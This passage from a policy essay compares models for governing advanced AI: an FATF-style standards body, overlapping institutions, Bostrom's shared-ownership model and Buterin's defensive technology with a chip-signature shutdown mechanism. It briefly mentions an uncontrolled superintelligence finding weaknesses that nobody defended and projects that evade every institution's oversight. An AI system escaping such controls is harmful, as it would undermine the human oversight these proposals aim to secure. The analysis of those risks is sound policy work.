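Its closest model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. In May, Fortune (2026) published a similar argument, based on the difference between AI, which private companies build on commercial infrastructure, and nuclear weapons, which came from state programmes with identifiable sites. The FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration. It had 16 members then and has 40 now, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. It judges whether countries regulate their banks properly but doesn't inspect the banks itself. It puts countries that fall short on a grey list or, in the worst cases, a black list. Banks risk fines of billions of dollars if they mishandle a risky client, so many stop doing business in listed countries.

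Trager suggests that, in AI, the Netherlands could withhold lithography machines from a listed country, South Korea could withhold memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan could withhold chipmaking materials.

This would be much better than the MIRI draft for citizens who want a say in their own rules. The Nairobi company would need permission from a Kenyan regulator, whose decisions it could challenge in a Kenyan court. It would not need a signature from an American or Chinese inspector. The student in Toronto could vote against the government that wrote the Canadian rules.

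Poorer states might not feel much freer, though. The FATF put Kenya on its grey list in February 2024, and Kenya isn't one of its 40 members. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Governments have also used the FATF's standard on terrorist financing as an excuse to restrict charities, which is partly why the FATF revised the standard in 2023. An AI body's standards wouldn't really be voluntary unless the countries it judges had a seat on it and could appeal its decisions.

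Trager says the adoption of standards would be easy to verify, because anyone can read a country's laws and executive orders. But laws don't show what is happening inside a data centre, so he would also use information from developers and the companies that supply their computing power. That should catch most commercial projects, but a military laboratory with its own chips would report nothing, even if its government had written the standards into law.

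The FATF also faces a test of whether it can discipline its strongest member, the United States. Bullough's *Can a Task Force set up to punish the little guy* argues that the country has broken its promise to make shell companies more transparent. Just Security's *The Financial Action Task Force* reports that the FATF was evaluating the United States in March 2026, and describes the evaluation as one of the few remaining outside influences on Washington. A critical report might embarrass American officials, but the FATF seems unlikely to go much further. Banks fear its lists largely because they need access to dollars, so the lists have little force against the country that issues dollars.

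Chips give other countries somewhat more leverage, since no American company can replace the Dutch chipmaking machines. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection and are very unlikely to cut off the United States over a safety standard. Trager expects Washington and Beijing to join anyway, especially if their trading partners do, and Helberg's interest in joint work on real-world harms slightly supports Trager's view. But in its AI plan, quoted by Nextgov, the administration criticises international efforts for producing burdensome rules and giving Chinese companies too much influence.

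Trager describes the body as a foundation for further measures, and many people who want something stronger could accept it on those terms. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) describes a possible path from voluntary pledges to binding rules and then an international enforcement body. Amodei has backed a global standards body, according to Regroup Playbook. Researchers at MIRI argued in 2025 that governments should build the ability to halt AI development before they agree to use it, and future inspectors would learn from computing companies' reports where most of the large clusters are. The prospect of building on the body attracts these people but worries Kratsios. The founders could reassure him a little by requiring a new treaty, ratified at home, before the body could hire any inspectors.

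### Many bodies at once

Governments could also do without any central body. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions, none with authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way, with treaties, a scientific panel, several funds and networks of cities. For AI, different institutions would assess the science, set standards, spread the benefits and deal with security threats. Each could have its own members, and some could begin without a treaty.

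Something like this is already forming. Regroup Playbook reports that at the General Assembly in September 2026, Britain suggested global principles, Türkiye a UN convention and Austria an instrument on autonomous weapons. The same week, the United States and China agreed on an "incident line" for AI emergencies (The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*). In July, 29 countries had signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in China. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents a September statement on technology by G20 ministers as the start of an American response.

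Of all the alternatives, a system of several separate institutions offers states the most protection against a body that can't be removed. A government that thinks one institution is biased can turn to another. If one body bans a harmless method by mistake, others can keep using it, and people can compare the results. With no central body to capture, nobody would have to win control of the whole system.

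But powerful countries gain most from having a choice of institutions. In the 1980s rich countries wanted stronger protection for patents and copyright than they could get at the UN's intellectual property agency, so they moved the subject into trade negotiations, where they had more to offer and more to threaten with. Smaller countries can also struggle to staff one delegation, let alone six. Smaller bodies don't necessarily give outsiders a voice either. Perfil notes that the Global Partnership on AI requires its members to endorse principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, even if they had no part in writing them.

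The greatest danger is that a project falls outside every institution's mandate. Suppose one agreement covers AI and biological weapons, another covers cyberattacks, and a third requires tests before companies sell a model. A government that trained a self-improving system for its own army, on its own chips, might not break any of them.

Restricting access to markets could deal with some of the holdouts. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members should admit only AI companies that accept testing before release and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Few companies would want to lose all those customers. But a company can keep its best model for its own research and sell only weaker ones, and an army doesn't depend on customers. Market restrictions therefore offer little protection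 against the danger that advocates of an inspectorate fear most.

Supporters of a central authority could still work with a regime complex, in which several institutions divide the work. They don't need one organisation to run scientific panels, technical standards and chip-sharing schemes, and might do better without those distractions. They would insist only that one of the institutions have binding power over the largest training runs. How much that institution could do would determine whether the result was still a regime complex or a global AI authority with some minor bodies alongside it.

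### Shares in the company that builds AGI

Bostrom had earlier considered universal surveillance as a response to dangerous technology, but *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model much closer to the present system. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments everywhere would be encouraged to buy their shares. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could stop unsafe projects, while other countries would regulate AI within their own borders. Bostrom isn't highly confident in the model but thinks it is worth comparing with grander ones.

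Shareholders in many countries would have a reason to protect the company's property, and rivals could share in its success instead of racing against it. Property law is also old and well tested, unlike the constitution of a new world body. No inspector would interview researchers or decide what they may publish.

Political influence would depend on money, though. Bostrom compares the model with an American government project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient for world share ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If the 4.2% of people who live in the United States shared a national project equally and nobody else got anything, it would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96, so open investment is slightly less unequal. But by the same method, a project shared equally among the people of Forethought's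 nine founding countries, about 9% of humanity, would score 0.91, about the same as open investment.

Control could be more concentrated than ownership. As an illustration, Bostrom suggests three classes of share with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 90% of the shares were in the first class, 9% in the second and 1% in the third, that last 1% would carry about 85% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer votes and profits to be widely spread, but also suggests giving the 1,000-vote shares to founders and other key parties. Kenya could spend $20 billion on 1% of a company worth $2 trillion and still have almost no say.

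The protections for property could also remove a useful check on the company. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is unlikely to become a world government because its own government could take it over. Under Bostrom's model, the host government would promise not to nationalise the company, and lawyers would make any seizure as difficult and costly as possible. The host could still regulate the company. But in the version with a single leading company, the host might also help it buy competitors and keep advanced chips from the remaining ones. Citizens would then rely heavily on one country's regulators to control a company that the same country's government had made dominant.

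Shares are also a weak incentive for a state that refuses to join. Beijing might welcome the dividends, but if it believed that AGI would decide the next war, it would want its own. Bostrom acknowledges that the host might restrict sales of the best AI for military reasons, which would confirm that belief.

MIRI could hardly accept this as a first step, since the plan is to build AGI and MIRI wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Supporters of a less drastic inspectorate might accept it. Bostrom leaves room for international agreements on safety, so an inspectorate could set the limits while shareholders owned the companies. The body that enforces the rules would then be separate from the companies that hold the most powerful AI.

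### Better defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, focuses on the harms AI could cause rather than on AI itself. In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he argued for speeding up the development of technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, especially those that don't need a central power to run them. His examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, more secure software and tools that help people judge what is true online. He calls the approach "d/acc", where the d stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic, among other things.

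Suppose each person infected with an engineered virus would normally infect 1.8 others. If better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps halved that number to 0.9, the outbreak would die out without anyone having to monitor biologists' messages. If each person would normally infect six others, halving the number would only slow the virus. Defences like these don't depend on a hostile state's cooperation, so they work even if it has refused every treaty. They also leave researchers free to publish and companies free to train models.

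But defensive tools don't stop anyone from building a dangerous system. Some also help attackers, since a program that finds flaws in software is as useful to an attacker as to the software's owner. Scher and colleagues warn that defenders may fall behind at first. An uncontrolled superintelligence could presumably also find weaknesses that nobody had thought to defend.

Buterin's readers seem to share his distrust of central power. He ran nine Twitter polls asking whether people would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years or let one group monopolize it. The group was a company, a government or an international body, depending on the poll, and the majority chose delay every time. His followers aren't representative of the general public, but the result suggests that many people who dislike a joint AI project might tolerate an inspectorate.

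Supporters of a strong authority can accept defensive technology more easily than the other alternatives, because it helps whether or not an authority exists. It could also make an authority less intrusive, since inspectors could ignore small computing clusters for longer if hospitals, water supplies and computer networks could withstand most attacks.

Buterin has also moved some way towards supporting a central authority. In January 2025 he suggested a last resort in case AI advanced too quickly for defences to keep up. Large-scale AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any of them refused, the world's available compute could fall by 90–99% for a year or two. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could switch off one country's chips and leave an ally's running. This would be a very powerful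 central institution, but it could not single out a company in Nairobi for punishment. It would still need every owner to install the mechanism, and a state that kept its chips out could continue training while everyone else stopped.
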